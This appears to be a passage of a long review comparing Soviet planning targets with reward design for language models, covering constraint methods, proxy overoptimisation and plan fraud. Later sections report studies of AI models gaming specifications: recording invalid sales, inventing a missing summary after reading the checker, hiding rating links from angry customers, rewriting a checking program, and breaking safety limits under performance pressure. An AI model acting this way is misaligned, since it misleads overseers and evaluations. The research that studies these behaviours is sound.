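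With the full rubric, the stronger grader's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions peaked around step 200, then fell by 21.5 points by step 600. With dropout, where training ignored half the criteria, the score fell by 16.4 points. Averaged over the last 200 steps, it was 57.4 with dropout and 50.4 with the full rubric. Dropout helped less on medical questions, raising the score from 28.2 to 30.1. Peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, so it mainly limited the damage from long training. The stronger grader also used rubrics, so these tests would not detect harm to qualities that no criterion covered.

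Dropout works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and training drops each one independently half the time, a tidy layout still earns points seven times in eight. Yang and colleagues grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This improved the stronger grader's scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes they tried.

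Other researchers revise the criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors during training to rewrite criteria and reweight groups of criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before reinforcement learning begins. The best evidence for revision during training still comes from Baldo and colleagues, whose changing list of penalties improved answers on outside benchmarks.

### More criteria or better ones?

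The number of judges or criteria seems to matter least. Ensembles improved little beyond four or five members, and with one version of Llama, ten equally weighted safety rules did no better than one chosen at random. Yang and colleagues got better results when they scored only half the criteria at a time. But when they ignored 60 per cent of the medical criteria, the results were slightly worse than when they used them all, so a policy does need to be scored on some range of criteria.

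There is more evidence that independence helps. For the same nominal number of judges, reward models built on different original language models made better ensembles. Dropout was also more effective at the same rate when similar criteria were dropped together.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of grader quality. Mahmoud and colleagues kept the rubrics the same and changed only the grader. The stronger grader cut the loss in overall quality by 58 per cent on medical questions and 81 per cent on science questions. These figures come from one training run per grader in each subject, and all four trained models still got lower overall ratings than the untrained one.

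## Hard limits instead of extra objectives

Rubrics let a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, and penalties similarly let a large enough gain make up for breaking a rule. Suppose a mill earns a bonus of 3 rubles for each extra metre of cloth and pays a fine of 2 rubles for each metre it makes on overtime. It still gains 1 ruble on each extra metre made on overtime. If planners ban overtime instead, and can enforce the ban, no amount of extra cloth makes up for breaking it.

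A program can sometimes enforce a limit directly. Osei suggested ending the cleaning robot's episode, or removing the actions it was misusing, once it had gamed the sensor a set number of times. Developers can likewise cut off a language model's answer at 1,000 tokens. But a program can block every unsafe or misleading answer only if it can detect them all. Developers usually have to train the model to avoid such answers, and training only makes them less likely.

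### How training enforces a limit

The standard framework for hard limits is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has situations, actions and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more scores, each with a threshold, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those that meet every threshold. The thresholds normally apply to each score's average.

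Most researchers solve such problems with the Lagrangian method. If r is the average reward, c is the average cost and d is the limit on the cost, training maximises

r − λ × (c − d)

The multiplier λ is the current price of the cost. After each round of training, the program updates it:

new λ = λ + η × (c − d), but never less than zero

Here η is a step size that the developer chooses. The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls when the agent has room to spare. *IR³* (2026) compares it to a thermostat, and *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) builds the same rule into GRPO.

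In this invented example, a chatbot's answers are x thousand tokens long and have a quality of 4x − x². Left alone, the chatbot writes 2,000 tokens, but the designer sets a limit of 1,000. For any given multiplier, the best length is 2 − λ/2 thousand tokens. With a step size of 1, training goes like this:

| Round | Multiplier | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,500 |
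| 3 | 1.5 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1,125 |
| Eventually | 2 | 1,000 |

A fixed penalty of 2 points per thousand tokens would have produced the same answers. The Lagrangian method still penalizes long answers, but the designer chooses the length and training finds the penalty. This helps when conditions change. If the quality of an answer became 6x − x², the chatbot would return to 2,000 tokens under the fixed penalty, whereas the multiplier would rise to 4 and hold the length at 1,000.

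The result depends heavily on the step size. With a step size of 5, the multiplier jumps from 0 to 5, which makes an empty answer the best choice, and then drops back to 0. The chatbot alternates forever between 2,000-token answers and empty ones. Its average is exactly 1,000 tokens, so it meets the limit without ever writing an answer of the right length. *RedRFT* (2025) reports that a badly chosen step size can cause severe swings in the multiplier and make training unstable.

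A developer can combine limits with ordinary objectives. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses a single weighted sum as the reward. The designer sets the weights on some objectives, and training sets the multipliers on the others.

### Three Soviet limits

The wage fund, the only labour target Kosygin kept in 1965, had been a weak limit in its early years. Granick describes huge overspending in the 1930s. He thinks a lack of reliable output figures may help explain why officials hesitated to let the State Bank control wage payments. By the late 1940s, the controls were good enough to stop the overspending.

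Stricter enforcement increased the pressure to raise gross output. A director who needed higher wages to attract skilled workers could no longer just overspend. He had to raise gross output per worker, because workers' earnings depended on it. Granick found that this link continued unchanged after 1965. It gave managers some reason to economise on labour, which was an advantage over a bonus for total gross output.

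The wage fund also failed to do what Kosygin had intended, which was to keep pay in line with the supply of goods. Kushnirsky gathered from planners that total wages in an annual plan usually exceeded the supply of consumer goods by several billion rubles. The real gap was larger, because some of those goods sat unsold for years. After 1979, planners set the wage fund as an amount per unit of output, so it could grow as output grew. Kushnirsky expected that they would have to add an absolute ceiling.

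The employment ceilings in Moscow and Leningrad were more direct because they capped the number of employees. But enterprises could ask for exemptions, and some that the authorities considered very important, especially in construction, got special permission from the Central Committee to hire people from outside. According to Kushnirsky, the authorities also wanted a single source of information about this hiring and better reasons from the enterprises that asked for it. He doesn't say how many requests succeeded, so it is hard to judge how much the ceilings limited employment.

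The delivery rule of 1976 and 1977 was meant to stop factories from offsetting a shortfall to one customer with a surplus to another, so it subtracted every shortfall from a factory's credited sales and ignored every surplus. It had little effect on deliveries, partly because it penalized shortfalls financially instead of prohibiting them, and managers could recover the money from other bonus funds. The plans also kept changing, because ministries had been able since 1967 to revise an enterprise's output targets during the year with Gosplan's approval. Many factories were probably also short of supplies such as steel, and couldn't make their deliveries without them, whatever the fine.

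### Stopping before a proxy fails

A designer can also put the limit on the proxy. Raising a proxy often improves the true objective at first and later harms it. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) called the value where the harm begins the "proxy point" and tried to train each proxy up to that point and no further.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a line from the original conversation. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures of wording and variety stood in for the true objective. When they trained GPT-2 on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell.

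Finding the right limits for both rewards at once was harder because the rewards were correlated, so training on one also changed the other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the results of all their runs and used its highest point, the joint proxy point, to set the limits. These limits worked better than the pair they had found by looking at each reward separately.

They then compared several ways of using the proxy points. "Closeness" here means staying close to the original model's behaviour.

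| Method | What training pursues | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of both rewards | Minimum closeness |
| PPO-SAT | Both rewards near their proxy points | None |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of both rewards | Each reward no higher than its proxy point, minimum closeness |
| μ-PPO | Closeness | Each reward at least at its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness | Each reward exactly at its proxy point |

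In ξ-PPO the multipliers can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it overshoots.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO performed best, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end, possibly because the intent score kept rising past its proxy point under μ-PPO. All-PPO kept both rewards below their limits but scored worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. When they trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO held up better than ordinary PPO. The comparison was reasonably fair because the researchers used ten preliminary runs to choose PPO's weights and ten to find the proxy points.

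The benefit depended on setting the limits accurately. When they were 10 per cent too low, the true score rose quickly but levelled off early. When they were 10 per cent too high, training pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful.

To find the right thresholds, the researchers had to measure the true objective, which designers usually can't do easily. Another version of the method searched for the thresholds during a single training run, which saved a lot of computation but still required measuring the true objective throughout. The range of plausible thresholds was also small, so the search may have started close to a good answer. The researchers used the same measure of the true objective to set the thresholds and to judge the results, so the experiment could not have detected harm to any quality that measure left out.

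### Safe on average

Developers have used limits mostly to stop language models from giving harmful answers. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes training one model to score helpfulness and another, called a cost model, to score harm. The language model then learns to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm within a limit. The researchers wanted to limit the harm of every answer but found that too hard to guarantee, so they limited the average harm.

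When a limit applies to the average cost, safe answers can offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two answers, where a cost above zero means an answer is unsafe. If the costs are −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets its limit even though one of the two answers is unsafe.

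They fix this by counting any cost below zero as zero. The costs become 0 and 5, the average becomes 2.5, and the penalty on unsafe answers keeps growing. The Soviet delivery rule used the same arithmetic, with surplus deliveries in place of extra-safe answers.

Peng and colleagues tried both kinds of limit on a model whose average harm score was already below the threshold, even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make the model any safer, while the new rule steadily reduced the number of unsafe answers.

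They also compared the two limits on ordinary starting models. The cost model used in training judged safety in the first column of results, while GPT-4 was an outside judge. Safety figures are percentages of answers.

| Model and training | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before safety training | 44.0 | 23.7 | |
| Alpaca, average limit | 90.6 | 51.2 | −0.71 |
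| Alpaca, limit on each answer | 96.1 | 72.0 | +1.01 |
| Llama, before safety training | 41.6 | 22.0 | |
| Llama, average limit | 76.7 | 45.9 | −1.20 |
| Llama, limit on each answer | 91.5 | 68.6 | +0.16 |

Limiting each answer worked clearly better according to both judges, and it did not reduce helpfulness. Ignoring surpluses therefore helped here, though it had done little for Soviet deliveries, probably because the training program applied the penalty to every answer, while Soviet ministries could revise targets halfway through the year.

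GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of the answers unsafe, so the limit on each answer was a stronger penalty rather than a guarantee. Later work has tried to provide other kinds of guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even its average limit, and proposes a method that meets it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

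Compensation can also occur between tasks. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to finish tasks within a budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. The budget varied from task to task, and the agent could see how much it had left. A single limit on overspending across all budgets would let an agent exceed the tight ones and compensate by staying within the generous ones. For example, if half of all tasks had tight budgets and the agent could overspend on 10 per cent of tasks overall, it could overspend on 20 per cent of the tight ones and never on the others. Lamb and colleagues therefore gave each budget its own multiplier.

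Designers sometimes want low values in some cases to compensate for high values in others. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits the average length of a model's answers to mathematics problems, so that the model can use fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones. A single long answer harms nobody if the total computing bill stays within bounds.

### What happens at the threshold

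An agent has no reason to do better than a limit requires. Once the average cost falls below the limit, the multiplier drops towards zero and training goes back to optimizing the main reward. Kushnirsky wrote that Soviet enterprises "will find ways to comply with directives, but will do no more".

In LACONIC, answers during training quickly settled close to the limit. That is a good result when the limit is where the designer wants the model to be. It did not carry over fully to new questions, as these averages from four mathematics tests show:

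| Limit in training (tokens) | Length in tests (tokens) | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5,176 | 51.1 |
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 50.3 |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 49.1 |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 48.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 47.1 |

The answers exceeded the limit in every case, by 23 to 64 per cent. The tests included harder problems and allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 in training.

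Still, the model's answers became less than half as long, with hardly any loss of accuracy at the 2,000-token limit. On tests of general knowledge and logic, which were not part of training, it scored 31.7 per cent, against 32.3 per cent after ordinary GRPO. By contrast, a heavy length penalty badly damaged accuracy on trivia questions in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, although the models and tasks were different.

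Liu and colleagues had to change the textbook method to get this result. The usual form gives an answer shorter than the limit a negative cost, which increases its reward. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, the multiplier is 1, and cost is the excess length as a share of the limit. A correct answer of exactly the permitted length earns 1 point, but a wrong answer of almost no length earns almost 1 point too, because it leaves nearly all of the permitted length unused. When Liu and colleagues used this form, the model's answers became extremely short and useless early in training. They fixed this by giving no credit for staying under the limit, the same change that Peng and colleagues made for safety.

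A threshold can also make an agent give up. One of the rewards that Lamb and colleagues tested gives −1 for exceeding the budget, 1 for succeeding within it and 0 for failing within it. Suppose an attempt at a task either succeeds within the budget, with probability p, or goes over. The average reward for trying is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is negative when p is below one half, so the agent does better by stopping at once, which gives 0.

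This reward generally produced the best compliance with budgets, but other rewards usually produced more successes. A reward whose penalty grew gradually with overspending most often ranked first for success within a single budget. Cutting the agent off at its budget, the only truly hard limit in the study, was not the best method on either count. Lamb and colleagues note that attempts that run over budget can still show an agent how to solve a task, which helps most when successes within budget are rare. They used only one random seed in each setting, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

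Rosefielde and Pfouts, in *Economic Optimization and Technical Efficiency in Russian Enterprises*, describe the same problem with Soviet bonuses that began only at a threshold. A manager who found he couldn't reach the threshold might do as little as possible, although informal rules could still restrain him.

Someone also has to choose the threshold, which can bring back the problem of choosing weights. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), a looser limit on harm made the model more helpful but less harmless. The researchers chose a limit of 1.495 because it balanced the two well. Choosing a limit this way trades one objective against the other, much as setting a weight does.

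### Limits on the wrong quantity

A hard limit restrains only the quantity it applies to. Rosefielde and Pfouts modelled a Soviet factory that maximises output when some of its inputs are rationed. Each binding limit gives the rationed input a multiplier, or shadow price, which makes the factory use it sparingly. An input without a ration gets no such price, so if money isn't short either, the factory keeps using that input until another unit adds nothing to output. A limit on steel would then not stop the factory from wasting labour. Rosefielde and Pfouts derived this result mathematically and did not test it on data from real factories.

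Safety limits on language models have a similar gap, because they cap the cost model's score rather than harm itself. The cost model classified 96 per cent of the retrained Alpaca's answers as safe, but GPT-4 classified only 72 per cent as safe. Part of this gap arose because GPT-4 was already the stricter judge before the retraining and mostly assessed different prompts. But the gap grew from 20 to 24 percentage points for Alpaca and from 20 to 23 for Llama, so the policies may also have learned to exploit the cost model slightly. A high-probability guarantee about the cost model's score would not close this gap.

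*IR³* proposes a limit on reward hacking itself. The method estimates how much of a model's reward comes from exploits, then uses a multiplier to keep that estimate below a ceiling. It can restrain only the exploits that the estimate includes. Likewise, the guarantee for Osei's cleaning robot held only because its cost function counted every exploit.

Limits on tokens and steps avoid most of this trouble. A developer who wants to save computing time can count tokens exactly, and an agent can't make 2,000 tokens count as 1,000. This may be why the results for budgets are cleaner than those for harm.

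### When a limit gives way

Developers often decide in advance how strictly to enforce a limit. LACONIC caps the multiplier on its length penalty, and the researchers' formula sets that cap at 1 when the limit is 2,000 tokens and the maximum length is 4,000. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens then still earns at least 0.5 points after the penalty, while a short wrong answer earns nothing. Without the cap, the multiplier could grow until short wrong answers scored higher than long correct ones. One of Lamb and colleagues' rewards has a similar cap, so a success over budget never scores below a failure within it. Both caps are sensible, but they mean that an agent can sometimes gain by breaking the limit.

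The Soviet exemptions were less predictable. An enterprise's chance of being allowed to exceed the employment ceiling depended on how important the authorities thought it was, and it could always ask again. Enterprises also asked for higher staff limits whenever their output targets went up. Kushnirsky thought many of these requests were artificial, and the job cuts at Shchekino support his view, since the plant met its targets with about a tenth fewer people.

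Language models can also put results ahead of rules after training is over. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes tests in which agents had a performance target that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety limits. In some scenarios the agent was told to achieve a particular result, and in others it was only under pressure to score well. Twelve leading models of the time broke a limit in anywhere from zero to 62.8 per cent of cases, and most did so in at least 25 per cent. Some models later judged their own actions to be unethical, so they had apparently been able to recognise the limits they broke.

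## Gaming the measurement and the target

A factory could also fulfil its plan without improving its products, by falsifying its figures or getting an easier target. *Prices, Planners, and Producers* (Harrison, 1998) lists five ways Soviet producers got more reward for less effort. They could lie about their output, do only what the plan measured, complain that their targets were impossible, conceal spare capacity, or underperform on purpose so that planners would expect less of them next time.

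Adding an indicator doesn't by itself stop people from gaming the measurement or the target, because someone still has to report a figure for the new indicator and someone has to set its target.

### Fixed prices for new products

Soviet planners valued a factory's tractors, pumps and spare parts in rubles so that they could add them up. Prices were rising fast by 1928, so a factory judged in current rubles could have met its target just by charging more. From 1928 to 1950 planners therefore valued output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27". They used these prices only in plans and reports, not in actual sales.

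This blocked the easiest kind of cheating for goods that already had a price. But soon most products were ones no factory had made in 1926/27, so someone had to invent a price for them. In the early years the factory did this itself, using the product's wholesale price at the start of mass production or its average price over the first three months. Costs are usually high at that stage, because the factory makes few units and its workers are still learning.

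Suppose a new pump costs 1,000 rubles to make at first and 400 a year later. If its fixed price is 1,000 rubles, each pump still counts as 1,000 rubles of output. An old pump that also costs 400 rubles to make, but has a fixed price of 400, counts as only 400. By switching to the new pump, the factory could reach the same target with two-fifths as many pumps.

Harrison found a 1934 document that compared Soviet fixed prices with foreign ones. For metal products overall, the Soviet prices were about one and a half times the American prices of 1926/27. They were often four or five times the price of imports for new products, but at most 1.3 times for farm machinery, which factories already mass-produced. We would expect this pattern if factories had fixed their prices while costs were still high, though Soviet industry may also have been particularly inefficient at making unfamiliar machines.

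In 1935 planners told factories to convert the price of each new product to the 1926/27 level by comparing it with a similar existing one:

fixed price of new product = its current price × (fixed price of similar product / current price of similar product)

The factory chose which similar product to use for comparison. Say a new machine cost 1,000 rubles. If the factory compared it with an old machine that had a fixed price of 200 rubles and a current price of 400, the new machine's fixed price would be 500. If it instead used a machine introduced the year before, with a fixed price of 380 and a current price of 400, the new machine's fixed price would be 950. Harrison concludes that factories kept almost as much freedom as before.

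Officials had also decided that price revisions should not normally change any ministry's total output by more than 1 per cent, since larger changes would have contradicted published statistics. This rule helped keep the fixed prices of existing products from creeping up, but it also prevented planners from correcting the prices of most new products that factories had already overpriced.

By 1947 current prices were 25 times the fixed 1926/27 prices in some branches of the light and food industries, but equal to them in shipbuilding. Planners dropped the 1926/27 prices at the end of 1950, tried current wholesale prices for two years, then returned to fixed prices with 1952 as the base year.

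Harrison thinks the fixed prices limited gaming, because a factory could inflate its output only by launching a new product, or appearing to, and that took some effort. The remaining gaming shifted from raising prices in general to overpricing new products.

Prices were still a problem decades later. Kushnirsky reports that between 1975 and 1980 the average price of machine tools rose by 42.5 per cent, or about 7 per cent a year, and that of trucks by 43.7 per cent. Planners set low price forecasts, hoping to hold prices down. When prices rose faster than forecast, enterprises beat their ruble targets without producing more. However, average prices usually exceeded the planned ones by only 0.5 to 1 per cent, so for most goods this would have helped only enterprises already close to their targets. Kushnirsky also doesn't say how much of the price increases paid for better machines.

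### Output that existed only on paper

While gross output was the main indicator, managers could also manipulate the figures for unfinished goods. According to Kushnirsky, they understated the volume of these goods when drawing up the plan and overstated it when reporting results. If a plan allowed for 100,000 rubles' worth of half-built tractors and the factory reported 150,000, it gained 50,000 rubles of output on paper.

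The 1965 reform removed this opportunity by counting only goods that a buyer had accepted. But buyers could help factories cheat, as many had done before the reform. Harrison's *Forging Success* uses archive records of 59 trials from 1946 and 1947 and 88 Communist Party investigations from 1943 to 1962, all about false reports of plan fulfilment.

In one case that was investigated, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported on 31 August 1943 that it had fulfilled its plan for the month, but it did not finish the work until 15 September. By the end of September it was 44 per cent short of that month's plan. The provincial party secretary told the director to catch up within five days. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 per cent of the September plan, and four days later the minister congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition. Harrison thinks the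 prize probably exposed the fraud, because the workers knew they hadn't earned it and began to grumble.

A later fraud in Ukraine would have satisfied a rule that counted only sales. In November 1960 farms in the Ovruch district didn't have enough potatoes to meet their plan. The state purchasing office paid them 340 rubles a ton for 2,000 tons, which they promised to store and deliver in the spring. By spring the potatoes were gone, and the farms bought them back from the office at 700 rubles a ton. On paper the farms had sold the potatoes to the state and the office had sold them on at a profit, so both fulfilled their plans. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and the cities of eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes.

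The loss showed up in the farms' accounts, so a planner who compared their finances with their deliveries might have noticed a problem. An extra measure can expose a false figure if the person reporting the figure can't easily falsify the measure too.

An extra measure can also give managers one more number to falsify. A textile factory near Vladimir met its output target using equipment it had not declared, which made it look more productive than it was. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan raised its reported yield per hectare by leaving some of its land out of the figures. Neither would have gained from this if planners had looked only at total output.

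In the cases for which Harrison had figures, fraud averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party investigations. Typical false reports were probably much smaller, because large frauds were more likely to be discovered. Emigrants who had worked in the Soviet economy told earlier researchers that small falsifications were common and large ones rare.

The risk of severe punishment was usually low. Courts sentenced four people to death during the campaign of 1946 and 1947, but about four-fifths of the party cases ended in a transfer to another job or something milder.

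Stronger rewards for good figures may also encourage fraud. Harrison cites a 2009 survey of companies around the world by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Of the companies that gave senior executives no performance pay, 6.6 per cent reported accounting fraud, compared with 15.5 per cent of those where performance pay made up more than half of executives' earnings. Other differences between the companies could explain the gap, but it is a reason to be cautious about fixing a reward by giving more weight to a figure that the agent reports itself.

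Even managers who lied seldom claimed to have beaten the plan by much, although beating it earned a generous bonus. In 16 party cases with figures, the lowest claim was 100 per cent of the plan and the median was 100.9 per cent. One likely reason is that managers didn't want a harder plan the following year.

### The ratchet effect

When planners base next year's target on this year's output, managers have a reason to produce less than they can. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A factory that can make 110 machines and has a target of 100 may stop at 101, because making all 110 would earn a larger bonus once but raise the next year's target to 110.

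Granick thought the ratchet effect probably became important only after 1940, when directors began to stay in their posts long enough to face the harder plan. But he looked for the effect in data on industrial ministries from the early 1950s and did not find it. If a good year led to a harder plan, ministries that did well against their plans in one year should have done worse in the next, but they tended to do well again.

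This is weak evidence against the ratchet effect. Soviet complaints were about the plans of individual enterprises, for which Granick had no data. A ministry could give one factory a harder plan and another an easier one without changing its own total. Lasting differences between ministries could also hide the effect. Suppose one ministry alternates between 102 and 106 per cent of its plan, and another between 94 and 98. Each does worse after every good year, as the ratchet effect predicts. But in the combined data, a high figure in one year still tends to go with a high figure in the next. Granick adjusted for differences between years, which would not remove this pattern.

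Each new indicator could create its own ratchet effect. When Gosplan set norms for how much material a product should use, it started from the previous year's consumption and required a reduction. Kushnirsky says enterprises responded by keeping the norms loose enough that they could be cut each year and the plan still met. An enterprise that saved all the steel it could in one year would have been unable to cut further the next.

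Gosplan also had teams from Kushnirsky's institute inspect the capacity of representative enterprises. Kushnirsky thought this worked better than his colleagues' formulas for judging whether a plan was demanding enough. Inspectors could at least look for spare capacity without relying on the factory's output from the year before.

### Paying factories to choose an honest target

In 1971 Soviet planners began to introduce a bonus scheme that rewarded enterprises for proposing higher targets. The American economist Weitzman analysed it five years later in *The new Soviet incentive model*.

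The planners first gave the enterprise a tentative target and a bonus, B0, for meeting it. The enterprise could then choose a different target, which changed the bonus:

planned bonus = B0 + β × (chosen target − tentative target)

At the end of the year, the bonus also depended on actual output:

- If output was above the chosen target, the enterprise gained α for each extra unit.
- If output was below the chosen target, it lost γ for each missing unit.

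The scheme works if α < β < γ. The Soviet rules required α to be at least 30 per cent below β and γ to be at least 30 per cent above β.

In this invented example, the tentative target is 100 machines, B0 is 100,000 rubles, and α, β and γ are 600, 1,000 and 1,400 rubles. The manager knows that the factory can make 110 machines.

| Chosen target | Planned bonus (rubles) | Adjustment for output of 110 | Final bonus (rubles) |
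|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | +6,000 | 106,000 |
| 110 | 110,000 | 0 | 110,000 |
| 120 | 120,000 | −14,000 | 106,000 |

The manager earns the most by choosing the target he expects to meet exactly. If he chooses a lower one, each extra machine earns him 600 rubles instead of 1,000. If he chooses a higher one, each missing machine costs him 1,400 rubles, which is more than the 1,000 it added to the planned bonus.

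A manager who is unsure what the factory can produce does best, on average, by choosing a target that he has this probability of meeting:

(γ − β) / (γ − α)

With the figures above, the probability is 400 / 800, or one half. Raising γ to 2,000 rubles would increase it to about 71 per cent, so the manager would choose a more cautious target. Planners could therefore decide how reliable targets should be. Weitzman recommended a high γ for basic materials such as steel, because a shortage would hold up many other factories. He saw no sign that Soviet planners had seriously worked out how to set the three rates.

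The scheme rewards honesty about this year's capacity only if the tentative target doesn't depend on past results. Planners meant to fix the tentative targets and rates for five years at a time. Weitzman thought this would greatly reduce the ratchet effect but not remove it.

Suppose planners reset the factory's tentative target every five years to match its output in the fifth year, and leave B0 unchanged. A factory that makes 110 machines in the fifth year earns 110,000 rubles that year, but its tentative target then rises to 110 and it can earn only 100,000 a year. If it chooses a target of 100 machines for the fifth year and makes 100, it loses 10,000 rubles but keeps its old tentative target. It can then earn 110,000 rubles in each later year that it makes 110 machines. The five-year gap between resets removes the factory's reason to hold back early in the plan, but leaves a strong reason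 to do so near the end.

The scheme also assumes that planners know the true output. If a factory could safely report machines it had not made, it would do best to promise 120 and report 120. Weitzman also assumed that the factory could not change its inputs or its mix of products, which rules out much of the gaming described in earlier sections. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) extended the analysis to several objectives and to planners who adjust targets based on past results.

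It is hard to tell how well the scheme worked. Lecture slides from AUEB, a university in Athens, attribute its failure in practice to the ratchet effect. Granick found no serious evidence that individual enterprises had received stable five-year targets. In ministry data for 1971 to 1975, he also found that the five-year plan's figure for a given year had no independent effect on the annual sales plan, and he concluded that the attempt to weaken the ratchet had failed. But the same result would be expected under Weitzman's model, in which an enterprise chooses its target based on what it can produce, not on the tentative target. So the ministry data can't show whether planners ignored the five-year targets or enterprises chose honest ones.

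### False reports by language models

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes eight tests of models that developers had already trained and released. Several of them gave a model the chance to report false results or influence its own evaluation:

- A sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, such as one that belonged to a colleague.
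- A data-entry assistant had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The program that checked its work tested little more than the format of the answers.
- A customer-service assistant had to give every customer a link for rating its performance. It could raise its average by leaving out the link when a customer was angry.

The researchers tested leading models released in 2025, and every one gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. In one data-entry test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then invented a summary of the missing article.

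In that setting, telling the models to skip any task they couldn't solve greatly reduced gaming, to about 7 per cent for Grok and below 3 per cent for all the others. Prohibiting the specific exploit almost eliminated false sales. Both instructions had less effect on programming tasks where one of the tests expected a wrong answer.

### Learning to please the grader

Adding objectives might also change what a model learns about graders in general. A model trained on one task can learn a trick that works only on that task. If it trains on many tasks with different flaws, it may gain more from learning to work out what each grader rewards.

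Suppose a model trains for 1,000 episodes. If they all use one environment with one flaw, a trick for exploiting that flaw can earn reward every time. If the developers spread the episodes evenly over 100 environments with different flaws, each trick can earn reward in only 10 episodes. But the habit of looking for what the grader checks could still earn reward in all 1,000.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

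*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) measured reward-seeking directly in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that had no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then checked which one it did. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to act on what it believes its grader rewards. It doesn't show that variety was the cause, because the study didn't compare this run with a less varied one.

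*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* provides some indirect evidence. It compares four pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming was higher after training in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The training included mathematics and programming problems, and some models also trained on a wider range of tasks.

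On average, gaming rose by 301 per cent in the programming settings and by 43 per cent in the others. The large rise in programming suggests that much of what the models learned was specific to that kind of work. The smaller rise elsewhere may mean that they also picked up a more general habit. But greater ability could explain part of this smaller rise, because some untrained models made too little progress on harder tasks, such as data entry, to have a chance to cheat.

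None of these results shows what happens when a developer adds another score to a composite reward. Van der Weij and colleagues' prediction is about how varied the training is, and adding scores doesn't necessarily make it more varied. If a model always sees the same five scores together, it can learn tricks for that combination. A direct test would be to train the same model with different numbers of objectives but equal computation, then measure reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues did.

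### From gaming an evaluation to damaging it

Wang and Huang applied the economic model of multiple tasks to AI. They conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will move from finding answers that the grader overrates (gaming the evaluation) to making the grader worse at telling good answers from bad ones (degrading the evaluation).

This is conjecture, but models have already done something similar on a small scale. For example, one of Khalifa and colleagues' models rewrote the program that checked its answers. The customer-service test checks for a milder form, in which an assistant keeps angry customers from rating it and so makes the ratings less informative for everyone who uses them.

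These examples don't show that the behaviour becomes more common as models become more capable. Khalifa and colleagues' model could damage the checking program because it had permission to edit the file, so access may matter as much as ability. Researchers could separate the two by giving weaker and stronger models the same access to an evaluation and comparing how often they tamper with it.

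## Does the planning record carry over to AI?

Soviet planners repaired their targets for decades, while most of the AI experiments described so far are only a few years old. The planning record would therefore be valuable if it could help predict what happens when AI developers add objectives. The argument that it can has four premises:

1. Planners and AI developers both measure less than they want.
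2. Factory managers and trained agents both respond strongly to the measures.
3. When Soviet planners added indicators, gaming moved elsewhere.
4. No difference between the two cases breaks the inference.

Together these imply that gaming will also move when AI developers add objectives. Adding objectives may still help, because gaming can shrink as it moves. Showing that it doesn't help would require evidence that the total loss from gaming didn't fall after planners added indicators, and nobody measured that loss.

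### Measuring too little

Planners and developers both measure only part of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* compares the problem of getting AI to do what people want with that of incomplete contracts, which leave out some of what matters to the people who sign them.

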